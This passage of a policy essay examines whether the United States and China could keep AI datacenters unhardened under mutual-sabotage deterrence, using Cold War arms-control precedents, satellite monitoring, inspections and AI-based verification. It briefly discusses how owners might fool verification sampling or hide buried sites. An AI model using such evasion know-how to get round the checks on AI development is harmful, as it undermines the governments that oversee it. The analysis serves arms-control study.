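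Schelling thought an unspoken limit had to mark a difference of kind rather than degree. Two enemies at war might both avoid nuclear weapons without discussing it, but they would be unlikely to settle separately on the same maximum bomb size. The limit could be arbitrary, such as a parallel of latitude, and could even favor one side.

Matters of degree are difficult partly because rivals misjudge each other. Suppose two states try to match each other's protective measures, but each overestimates what the other has done by 20 percent. If one adds 10 units of protection, the other sees 12 and adds 12, which the first sees as 14.4. The fourth reply is about 21 units, although both states only meant to keep up. Downs and Rocke included biased perceptions in a simulation of an arms race. They noted that a larger bias than they chose would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and a smaller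 one would be "historically naive."

Unwritten restraint has usually involved explicit communication. Bunn and Holloway (1998) reviewed Cold War cases in *Arms Control without Treaties?* and found that in most of the successes, one side offered to take a step if the other took a specified step in return. They believe secret talks came before all the successful conditional steps that followed the Cuban missile crisis in the 1960s.

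Unexplained restraint is easy to dismiss. Between 1953 and 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader for most of that time, cut his armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration decided that economic conditions had forced him to make the cuts, and made none in return. Beijing could likewise attribute unfortified American datacenters to economics, since their owners save money by building above ground.

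### Spy satellites

The most successful unwritten understanding is the superpowers' acceptance of each other's reconnaissance satellites. In 1950, a RAND report warned that Soviet leaders would see such satellites as a violation of sovereignty, according to Gallagher and Steinbruner's *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. President Eisenhower therefore wanted to set a precedent by launching a scientific satellite first. The Soviet Union set that precedent in 1957, when Sputnik passed over other countries without their permission.

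In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. When the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked about the cameras on Soviet satellites passing over France, Khrushchev replied that he objected only to aircraft. That August the first successful American photographic satellite returned more pictures of the Soviet Union in a day than the U-2 had in four years. The US government disguised the mission as science. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007) describes an intelligence estimate from the same month that concluded that admitting to the program would force the Soviet Union to react. Richard Leghorn, whose company made the satellite's camera, had argued in 1959 that secrecy was the problem because it made the program look like espionage. The government did not officially acknowledge its spy satellites until 1978.

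Moscow did not accept reconnaissance satellites at first. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* notes that the Soviet Union proposed banning satellite reconnaissance in a draft declaration on space, submitted to the United Nations in June 1962. The following spring, it proposed that countries should not have to return fallen satellites that carried spying equipment. American officials defended the principle of observation from space but said little about their own program. By then the Soviet Union was flying photographic satellites too, and in December 1963 it accepted a UN declaration that did not include the ban.

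The understanding survived accusations and weapons tests. In 1975 the Soviet Union was accused of blinding American satellites with lasers, but the Pentagon later decided that a gas pipeline fire was the most likely cause. The Soviet Union tested a satellite interceptor from 1968 to 1971 and again from 1976, and the United States destroyed one of its own satellites in a 1985 test. Yet neither country attacked the other's satellites, which the ABM Treaty had protected in writing since 1972.

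Conditions favored the unwritten understanding against attacking satellites. It was obvious what would violate it, a government would probably notice if it lost a satellite, and it could threaten the attacker's satellites in return. Both superpowers also wanted the pictures their satellites took. But the understanding covered attacks, not the weapons that could carry them out. Schelling had observed in 1960 that tacit understandings between the superpowers mostly concerned what they did with their weapons rather than what they possessed. A norm against hardening would restrict what states build, so it would be harder to leave unwritten than a promise not to attack datacenters.

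Restraint in construction has at least one encouraging precedent. In 1968, while Washington was proposing limits on missile defense, American satellites showed that the Soviets had stopped work on a new antimissile site near Moscow when it was two-thirds complete. Such restraint helped lead to the ABM Treaty four years later.

### The pause in nuclear testing

In March 1958 Khrushchev stopped Soviet nuclear tests but reserved the right to resume if other nuclear powers kept testing. They did, and he resumed that autumn. From early November the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing while their diplomats discussed a permanent ban. Eisenhower made the American pause conditional on the Soviet Union not testing.

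The talks stalled over inspection. American scientists had also realized that a large underground cavity could muffle a test, which made cheating look easier. In 1960 Schelling thought both sides were probably keeping to the pause in testing, except perhaps for the tests easiest to disguise. He thought each side held back because it expected the other to resume if it did, and that the arrangement might last for some time.

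The informal moratorium on nuclear testing lasted about another year. France, an American ally, began testing in February 1960. In the summer of 1961 the superpowers clashed over Berlin, and on August 30 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests. Its new series began two days later and included the largest nuclear explosion in history. Soviet engineers must have spent months preparing while the talks continued. The United States resumed testing within about two weeks.

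The pause in nuclear testing failed even though the rule was simple and most tests would have been easy to detect. Khrushchev wanted to resume testing because of an unrelated dispute, and France's tests gave him an excuse. If the United Arab Emirates housed American chips inside a mountain, China could similarly cite that to justify burying its own datacenters.

A government could also respond to a nuclear test far more quickly than to a bunker. Burying a gigawatt of computers might take four to 13 years. If a government noticed its rival's construction two years after it began and then built at the same speed, the rival would have the only protected datacenter for two years. The government could instead tighten controls on chip exports or threaten the site, but its rival might see either step as a new provocation rather than a reply in kind.

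In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, which were the hardest to monitor from a distance.

### The reductions of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and surface ships. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not require it to. An attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August had convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious danger, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organization.

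Unwritten measures can take effect quickly. Moscow learned of Bush's plan only hours before his speech. Koch (2012) recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that by the end of the next day, for the first time in more than 30 years, no American bombers were on alert. Gorbachev answered on October 5 with a plan that went further. Bush's plan called for dismantling or storing more than 4,000 warheads, while Bunn and Holloway put the expected Soviet withdrawals at more than 10,000. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin announced further Russian measures in January 1992, a day after Bush announced more of his own. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

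Both governments had reasons to withdraw these weapons. A study by the American Joint Staff had found nuclear artillery shells troublesome, expensive and largely obsolete, though the Pentagon's policy staff opposed giving them up. Moscow feared losing control of weapons in republics that might soon become independent. Restraint on burying datacenters could start just as easily while burial looks like a waste of money.

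The initiatives had no system of verification, so when American officials later accused Russia of failing to make all the reductions it had promised, there were no agreed inspections that could settle the matter.

### Which lines would work for datacenters

A rule against burial comes closest to the kind of line Schelling described. A site is either under rock or not, and digging takes long enough that a rival might notice. A rule against "excessive" protection would leave each government to guess what the other considered excessive. Dispersal has no natural limit either, because any cap on the number of sites would be arbitrary.

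An unwritten ban on underground datacenters would have to cover only frontier ones, because companies in the United States and China already have datacenters underground. Iron Mountain has one in a former mine in Pennsylvania, and Tencent has one in tunnels in the hills of Guizhou, in southwestern China. Separating frontier datacenters from the rest requires a size limit, and the two governments are unlikely to choose the same number without talking.

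Companies can also make a government's intentions harder to read. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, lists "problems of control" among the uncertainties that make an arms race harder to end. Governments controlled their own nuclear tests and spy satellites, but a company might buy an old mine for a datacenter because it is cool and cheap, and a rival could mistake this for government policy. A government that wanted to stop the work would have to tell the company, which is difficult if the understanding is secret.

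Different parts of a government can also send conflicting signals, and the other side then has to decide which to believe. In the 1980s the Soviet Union stopped testing antisatellite weapons and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration tested one in 1985, but the next year Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space, provided the Soviet Union continued its pause.

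### Whether Washington and Beijing see the same danger

Tacit bargaining also requires each side to know why the other is holding back. Schelling wrote, "In informal negotiation, the spirit bears most of the burden." Under MAIM, both governments would have to believe that one side's bid for superintelligence could threaten the other's survival and that exposed datacenters help prevent such a bid.

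Evidence of Chinese views is mostly indirect. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking agree that Chinese experts do not expect to fall decisively behind at any particular moment. They see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and they think open models will help China gain influence abroad. Mazarr is an American analyst summarizing other people's reports, and Chinese leaders may think differently in private. But the summary fits the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI.

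MAIM's supporters assume that China would be much more afraid, because it would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. IAPS identifies this as the first claim in their argument, and its essay treats it as open to question.

China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, launched in 2022, encourages companies to move computing from the crowded east to inland regions with cheaper land and electricity. Its stated aims are economic, but it also puts some datacenters farther from the coast, which a suspicious American analyst could interpret as dispersal.

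American policy is no closer to MAIM. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes global technological dominance a national goal. It also calls for military and intelligence datacenters secure enough to resist attacks by the most capable states. This is mainly to protect sensitive data, but Chinese officials could reasonably see it as a decision to harden. Mazarr adds that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay there, which gives them little reason to accept a rival's veto.

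Both governments have endorsed the UN norm against cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. That norm makes no exception for stopping a rival's AI project, so it fits a no-attack pledge better than it fits MAIM.

If neither government shares MAIM's premise, both may leave their datacenters exposed without intending it as a signal. By the time one of them became frightened, it would be late to explain that leaving them exposed had been part of a bargain.

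### Silence, statements and treaties

Each form has different strengths:

| | Silent restraint | Parallel statements | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, if neither side wants to harden | Days to months | Usually years |
| Deniability | High | Low | Almost none |
| Clarity | Enough for an obvious line | Depends on how well the two texts match | Can define terms and exceptions |
| Change of government | A successor may not know of it | A successor can drop it without notice | Binds a successor until it withdraws |

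Deniability matters most when a leader would look weak for agreeing. To end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey after Soviet missiles left Cuba, but only if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. A few officials could carry out that bargain, but a secret rule on datacenters could not guide the planners who approve construction or the companies that pay for it, because they would not know about it.

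Unwritten understandings have sometimes survived changes of leadership. The nuclear testing pause continued under Kennedy, and Yeltsin built on Gorbachev's promises. But informal cuts in military budgets and in the production of nuclear material ended after Khrushchev lost power in 1964 and the war in Vietnam escalated. Treaties can end too, but their withdrawal clauses usually require advance notice. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before it resumed testing in 1961, whereas the United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty.

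Parallel statements could be a middle course. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union separately declared that they did not intend to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea that October. Gallagher and Steinbruner explain that the two governments used this form for domestic political reasons. Four years later the Outer Space Treaty made the commitment legally binding. Washington and Beijing could each announce that they will not build or permit underground datacenters above a stated size, as long as the other does the same. They would need to compare drafts first, so that both used the same size and the same definition of "underground."

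Domestic law could make such statements more durable. Congress kept its conditional limits on antisatellite tests, in varying forms, through three presidencies until 1995. In 1992 it passed a law to end American nuclear testing after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. A similar law could deny permits for large buried datacenters until a rival began building one. This would bind companies as well as officials, and China could do the same through its own planning approvals.

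The two governments could also notify each other of large underground works. In the 1986 Stockholm agreement, which was politically but not legally binding, 35 states promised at least 42 days' notice of military exercises involving 13,000 or more troops. Before digging a tunnel, a government could disclose the tunnel's location, purpose and planned power supply.

Notification would turn part of a vague rule into a yes-or-no question, because any large undeclared tunnel would be a breach, whatever its purpose. It would also let the owner of a harmless project explain it before rumors spread. But both countries dig many mines, subway lines and hydroelectric tunnels, so the rule would be manageable only if limited to projects with a very large power supply. Their armed forces would probably insist on an exemption, which a government could use to hide a datacenter. A government could also declare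 a mine truthfully and install computers there years later, so the duty to notify would have to cover changes of use.

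## Defining a breach and checking known sites

A duty to announce large tunnels would cover only some forms of hardening. For the rest, the two governments would need to agree on a written definition, because an inspector can't check a building against a rival's idea of what is excessive.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend some imprecision in red lines for AI projects. They point out that laws with vague terms such as "reasonable" still constrain people, while tax law, which avoids such terms, is particularly fragile. The history of Dunkirk partly supports this, since France evaded a precise ban on one harbor by digging another. But courts decide what "reasonable" means in a particular case, and no court could do that for the United States and China. The United States could prove the breach at Krasnoyarsk only because the ABM Treaty specified where radars could stand. A workable norm would probably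 need a list of specific measures and a general rule against defeating the list's purpose.

### Sorting protective measures

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that hardening a target is very different for a datacenter facing a missile, software facing a hacker, and an employee facing assassination or bribery. Three questions help sort the possible measures: which attackers each one stops, whether outsiders can see it, and whether the owner can undo it. The first matters because a measure that stops thieves but not missiles leaves a rival's threat of a missile strike intact. The second matters because outsiders cannot complain about a measure they cannot see, and the third because a dispute over a measure can end with its removal if the owner is able to undo it.

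| Measure | Attackers it stops | Visible from above | Reversible | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, fences and locks | Thieves and small armed groups | Partly | Yes | Permit |
| Fire and flood protection | None, but it limits damage | Partly | Mostly | Permit |
| Security against theft of model weights | Criminals, disloyal staff and many spies | No | Yes, but outsiders could not confirm it | Permit |
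| Drone nets | Small drones | Yes | Within days | Dispute |
| Blast walls | Truck bombs and near misses | Yes | Within weeks | Dispute |
| Short-range air defense | Drones and some cruise missiles | Usually | Within hours, but it can return as quickly | Dispute |
| Backup sites | Anyone who can attack only a few places | Yes, but not their purpose | Rarely in practice | Dispute |
| Deep burial | Users of nearly all conventional weapons | Mainly during construction | No | Bar |
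| Missile defense of the site | Users of some ballistic missiles | Usually | Within days | Bar |
| Concealment | Anyone who has to find the target | No | Yes, once someone discovers it | Bar |

Drone nets should be the easiest of the disputed measures to accept. A tightly woven net hides whatever is under it, though, so the rule could require an open mesh. Blast walls protect transformers and generators from fragments but do little against a weapon that comes from above, so limiting overhead cover would matter more than limiting walls.

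Overhead cover is also the best way to define burial. A ban on anything "underground" would catch ordinary datacenters, which have basements and buried pipes. The rule could instead prohibit computing halls with more than, say, two meters of earth, rock or concrete above them. A concrete roof that thick would be hard to add discreetly. Covering one single-story building of 200,000 square feet, like those planned at New Carlisle, would take about 37,000 cubic meters of concrete, or roughly 4,000 truckloads. The building would also need much stronger columns.

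Short-range air defense is harder to settle because cruise missiles are one of the main weapons a great power would use against a datacenter. Limiting the speed of test targets, as the United States and Russia agreed to do in 1997, could help because propeller-driven drones are several times slower than most cruise missiles, though faster, jet-powered drones are narrowing that gap. The two governments could also cap the number of interceptors at each site, as the ABM Treaty did, so that a battery could stop a small raid but not a large one.

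Backup sites are the biggest gap in such a norm. A large cloud company owns dozens of datacenters, and almost any of them could take over some work from another, so banning backup sites would amount to breaking up the company. Realistically, a norm could at most require owners to declare the sites. A rival would then know where the work might move, but would still need to attack more sites.

Measures that are harmless individually can also be serious in combination. In the watcher and builder example, the watcher had a reason to strike early only if new defenses would push its chance of success from 80 percent to below 45. Suppose each permitted measure reduces the current chance by 15 percent. Three measures would lower it from 80 percent to 49, and a fourth would lower it to 42. An owner could therefore respect each limit and still alarm its rival, so the two governments would have to review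 each site as a whole from time to time.

### Why cybersecurity resists any limit

MAIM depends on AI projects being secure against terrorists but vulnerable to sabotage by rival states. Barnett and Scher's research agenda includes the open questions of whether projects will have that level of security and how to expose AI development to sabotage "by the right actors."

A level of security that stops criminals but not states is harder to find in software than in physical protection. Fixing a software flaw stops both criminals and foreign intelligence services from using it. States still have advantages, since they can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery or save up flaws that nobody else has found. But the gap between the two changes whenever either side improves, and an outsider cannot measure it.

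Suppose two governments agreed anyway to leave some opening in their datacenters' networks. The owner could close the opening in a crisis if it knew where it was, and its engineers might close it by accident if it didn't. Either way, a criminal could find it first. A promise to keep security mediocre in general would be no better, because the other side could confirm it only by breaking in.

Hendrycks and Khoja counted on laboratories' lax security as it was in 2025, but companies could tighten it. Monitoring could even speed up that change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as one way to check what a datacenter is doing, using security features built into its chips, such as a check at startup that nobody has altered the software. The same features make the chips harder to sabotage.

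A norm would therefore work better if it left cybersecurity alone and offered substitutes for the spying and covert sabotage that rivals lose as security improves. Declarations and visits could replace some of the spying. Covert sabotage is harder to replace. A joint off-switch might do it, and Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. Without something like this, better network security would gradually leave missiles as the main way to stop a project, even if both sides kept every promise about physical hardening.

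### How monitoring would work

Monitoring would start with each government declaring the coordinates, boundaries and power capacity of its large AI datacenters. Unlike the lists that India and Pakistan exchange, these declarations would also have to describe basements, roof thickness and any air defenses nearby.

The governments would first have to agree on what counts as one site. Epoch AI groups buildings that usually stand less than 10 kilometers apart, so an owner could evade that rule by building 11 kilometers away. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also counts chips as one cluster if they work together or if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. These connections matter more for training than distance does, but satellites can't measure bandwidth. A declaration could include both distance and bandwidth, so that rivals could at least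 check the distances by satellite.

Power is the most practical measure of size because it leaves visible traces. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt threshold would cover any site with the equivalent of at least about 118,000 H100 chips, slightly more than the leading sites had in mid-2024. The governments would have to lower the threshold as each new generation of chips did more work with the same electricity.

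Each side would then collect baseline satellite images of the declared sites. The best time to photograph a new datacenter is before it has a roof. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages an analyst can follow, from land clearing through foundations, steel frame and roof to cooling equipment. Images of the foundations can show how the owner plans to arrange the racks, and should also show a deep basement or unusually heavy supports. Governments and commercial suppliers have archives of older images, so an analyst can often see how a finished site was built.

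After that, an owner would give notice before digging below an agreed depth, thickening a roof or bringing in air defenses, and rivals would compare the notice with new images. They should expect some mismatches even when no one is hiding a breach. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the builder Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt datacenter were complete. An image from April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel was still only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the announcement may have been optimistic publicity or used "steel structures" in a different sense. A company that exaggerates to its investors could easily pass the same error to its government, so rivals should ask about a wrong date before making an accusation.

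A ban on concealment would protect this process, but it would need careful wording. Scher and colleagues define national technical means to include thermal images, intercepted signals and cyber operations as well as satellites. If a state promised not to obstruct any of these, a rival might argue that ordinary encryption broke the promise. A norm on hardening could instead ban only the obstruction of views from above. Because ordinary roofs also block those views, builders could leave foundations uncovered for an agreed number of days, long enough for a satellite to pass over in clear weather. The 1991 START treaty offers a precedent, as it let either superpower ask the other to display mobile missile launchers in the open for satellites to count.

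Site visits would settle questions that images could not, such as how deep a basement is or how thick a finished roof is. Governments may resist them. Soviet objections to on-site inspection were a stumbling block to arms control during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A visit to check for hardening could be fairly short. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a datacenter with its building plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, does at nuclear plants.

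Inspectors could make some checks without entering the building. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each country's inspectors lived beside one of the other's missile plants and monitored what came out of the gates. Inspectors at a datacenter's gate could look for drilling machines, missile launchers and thousands of concrete trucks without seeing the servers.

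The two governments would also need a forum for complaints, as the superpowers had under the ABM Treaty, but with deadlines. A month to answer a question about digging would be acceptable, but a government that had to wait that long for an explanation of a new air-defense battery might act before it got one. The rules should also specify how to treat a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that states can treat one as a violation in itself, or presume that it hides a worse one. Without such a rule, an owner could turn inspectors away indefinitely and say that nobody had proved a violation.

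### What public satellite tracking already achieves

Much of this monitoring is already happening without an agreement. Epoch AI says that when it launched its public database in late 2025, the database covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that coverage had reached 46 percent by December 3, 2026, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79 percent because nobody knows exactly how many chips are in use around the world. Most of the sites are still in the United States, but Epoch AI also tracks sites in China, and its *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger datacenter.

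Epoch's analysts usually start from a news story, a permit or a company announcement, then search satellite images for the site. They look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a datacenter from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

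The estimates of power are good but not exact. At a Google datacenter in Omaha, the analysts calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from the size and number of the fans, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In other cases where a reference value was available, the cooling model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. Product specifications suggest that errors could in principle reach a factor of two. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook the coolers for a different type and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

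Such errors would matter mainly for sites near the norm's size threshold. If four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, the estimate for a site that uses 100 megawatts could easily fall anywhere from 71 to 140. Governments could reduce the problem by asking owners to declare even sites that are well below the threshold.

Coverage is uneven, for reasons mostly unrelated to satellites. Epoch AI relies heavily on local building and air-quality permits, which many American authorities publish online and many other governments do not. Chinese datacenters often have their substations inside buildings, which removes one of the three usual clues. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Even when analysts have measured a site well, they often can't tell which company is using the chips.

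The Federation of American Scientists similarly finds that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding unknown sites or observing what a finished site is doing. Satellite images are therefore better suited to checking a rule against hardening than a rule about AI training. A finished datacenter changes little from the outside, so new digging or a second roof would stand out. Thermal images from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters apart, which might show whether a hall is running.

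Governments can afford the satellite images. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, monthly images of 100 sites would cost $3.6 million a year, and the major powers have better satellites of their own.

One American case shows how outside monitoring can correct a breach. In 2024, officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis. By April 2025, photographs taken from a hired plane showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an October satellite image showed 12, within a new limit of 15. A wall or a missile battery should be about as easy to count. But the people who complained could hire a plane and appeal to local officials, neither of which would be possible with a Chinese datacenter.

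### Are earthworks easier to control than AI?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study how technology affects arms control, think treaties to limit AI itself are bound to fail. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they base this on two properties of a technology. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, a treaty needs intrusive inspection, and if the technology is also widely used, that inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. They call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

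Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is hard to inspect because the same model can plan deliveries or a battle, and finding out which it does would require access to its algorithms, its training data and information about how its owner uses it. They therefore reject an IAEA for AI. States accepted nuclear inspectors partly because a reactor is separate from the rest of the economy, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

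The history of rockets fits the theory. In 1964 the superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces, partly because space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so the two governments could agree on limits without inspectors. By contrast, talks on banning antisatellite weapons failed in the late 1970s and the 1980s, when a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable one.

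A norm on hardening would restrict the building, not the AI inside it, so it avoids part of the verification problem. A datacenter under a mountain looks very different from one in a field, and an inspector can measure a roof without reading any code. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, deep burial and missile defense are more like warships. Ships are used throughout the economy, but a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, and the naval powers of the 1920s limited battleships without inspecting each other's shipyards.

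Other forms of hardening stay in the dead zone. Spare computing capacity looks exactly like ordinary capacity, and checking network security would expose everything Vaynman and Volpe say states will not reveal. Some building work is ambiguous too. A thick wall might keep out floodwater or reduce noise for the neighbors, and a strong roof might protect against tornadoes. Numerical limits would help, because an inspector could measure the wall without deciding why the owner built it.

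A norm against hardening is easier to check because it does not cover what the computers are doing, but for the same reason, governments could verify full compliance and still fear each other's datacenters.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments can sometimes make technologies easier to distinguish. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to give military AI systems recognizable features, such as distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. The same approach could work for buildings. If the largest cloud companies adopted a common above-ground design, with agreed limits on roofs and walls, any large datacenter with a different design would attract attention. The armed forces would be harder to persuade, since they have good reasons to protect their own computers.

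### What visits would expose

Inspectors inside a working datacenter could learn the number and type of its chips, how the owner connects and cools them, and who supplies the equipment. They could also see where the guards stand and which cables and pipes the site cannot run without. Vaynman and Volpe warn that rivals could exploit what inspectors learn about a country's military weaknesses and industrial secrets.

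Under MAIM, some of this exposure is intended. An owner could accept Beijing or Washington knowing where its transformers are, since satellites already show this. It would worry more about the information reaching terrorists or a state that had made no commitments, such as Iran. Inspectors' reports would therefore need as much protection as the datacenter's own plans.

Inspecting a datacenter before its chips arrive can remove much of the risk of exposing secrets, because the building is empty and holds few. Its basement, columns and roof are also easiest to examine then. Later visits could stay outside the computing halls unless images showed new work. The INF Treaty limited exposure by ending its inspections after 13 years, but that would work poorly for datacenters because an owner could start digging once the inspectors left.

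Visits to check how an owner uses its chips would have to go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting these visits to the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. States would then choose between accepting more intrusive inspections now and waiting years for engineers to develop less intrusive methods.

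### Inspection by AI

AI systems that inspect a datacenter and report only a verdict could in theory avoid that choice. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that research since MAIM's publication had given an "early yet promising picture" of how such verification might work. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, give the most detailed account of the parts it would need.

In one of their designs, the owner declares what its chips have been doing. Sensors record the site's power use, and a small computer cluster, secured by both governments, reruns samples of the declared work. If the results match, and the declared work accounts for all the computing the site could have done, the owner probably hasn't hidden anything. Other designs add a device that copies the data passing between chips. An AI inspector could then read the declared code inside the secured cluster and report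 only its conclusion.

Each step has unsolved problems. Running the same model twice can give slightly different results, so a mismatch does not prove cheating. An owner might write code designed to fool the sampling. Both governments would also have to trust the sensors and the cluster, even though one of them, or a supplier that one of them distrusts, would have made the equipment. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expected that, until much more research was complete, a determined state could probably get around the technical methods, and in July 2025 many of the devices had yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection need no new technology, but they work only if some people are willing to talk or are bad at lying.

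A yes-or-no verdict alone would be hard for the other government to trust. Suppose an AI inspector checks a site every day and wrongly reports a violation 1 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 97 percent, and the other government could not tell from a single "no" whether the violation was real. Repeated checks and a human follow-up would reduce this problem, but the follow-up would reveal some of the information the AI inspector was supposed to protect. Even if the verdict is correct, the rule being checked might not make anyone safer. Baker and colleagues point out that this is a separate question from which code ran, and no agreed test yet distinguishes ordinary automated research from the start of an intelligence recursion.

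No two rival governments are publicly known to have tried such an inspection. The Federation of American Scientists describes automatic searches for unknown datacenters as still mostly conceptual. Checking a declared site for hardening is a much simpler job for software, because a program that compares each new image with the site's baseline has far less to look for. Either government could run such a program on its own satellite images without the other's permission.

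## Finding undeclared or buried datacenters

Comparing satellite images with a baseline works only for sites that a government has declared. A norm against hardening also requires some assurance that nobody has an undeclared hardened site, because the norm would make such a site more valuable. If both powers left their declared datacenters exposed and one also had a secret bunker, that power could disable the other's projects while keeping its own.

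Detection, like sabotage, has to be more reliable the more a secret project is worth. If success were worth 20 times the project's cost, a 5 percent chance of staying hidden would be enough to break even, so to deter the attempt, a rival would need a more than 95 percent chance of finding the site in time.

### What a buried gigawatt site would reveal

The racks for a gigawatt of computers would cover about 30,000 square meters. If power equipment, pumps and passages bring the total to 100,000 square meters, and the halls are 8 meters high, miners would have to remove 800,000 cubic meters of rock. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so they would have to haul away 1.2 million cubic meters, or 60,000 truckloads of 20 cubic meters each. Over two years, that is 82 truckloads a day. Piled 10 meters high, the waste would cover 12 hectares.

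Heat would reveal the site for as long as its computers run. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so cooling towers that removed a gigawatt of heat this way would evaporate about 36,000 tonnes of water a day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. Cooling with river water or seawater instead would avoid the vapor but release a large stream of warm water, which thermal satellites might detect.

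None of these signs proves that a site is a datacenter. Digging the Gotthard railway tunnel in Switzerland produced about 28 million tonnes of rock, 13 times as much as digging these halls would. A large nuclear power station already releases about two gigawatts of heat, and a datacenter next door would raise that by only half. Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish datacenters from other projects.

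When targets are rare, false alarms can also outnumber real finds. Suppose a country has 500 large excavations, one of which hides a datacenter. Analysts recognize a datacenter 90 percent of the time but also wrongly flag 2 percent of the other sites. They would flag about ten ordinary excavations and probably the datacenter, so each flagged site would have only about an 8 percent chance of being the datacenter. That would be a very poor basis for an attack, but a list of about 11 sites is short enough to ask the country about each one.

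### Smaller sites, old mines and split projects

The signs shrink with the site. The table scales down the example, using the efficiency of Colossus 2 to estimate computing power.

| Power | H100-equivalents | Truckloads of rock | Truckloads a day over two years | Water evaporated a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 1.2 million | 60,000 | 82 | 36,000 tonnes |
| 100 megawatts | 118,000 | 6,000 | 8 | 3,600 tonnes |
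| 10 megawatts | 12,000 | 600 | Fewer than 1 | 360 tonnes |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts for sites nobody is trying to hide. It relies on an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every datacenter above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. At one megawatt the cooling equipment resembles a supermarket's, and at 100 kilowatts the whole datacenter fits in a shipping container. The paper acknowledges that this limit is based on one analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

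Power records have a similar limit. An estimate cited in the paper puts the number of datacenters above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check individually. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a lot of power around the clock, and a datacenter's owner could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. They also cite an estimate that each year chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, the same computing power would need about 12 megawatts in five years, close to the limit of satellite detection, although by then that much computing power would also be further behind the frontier.

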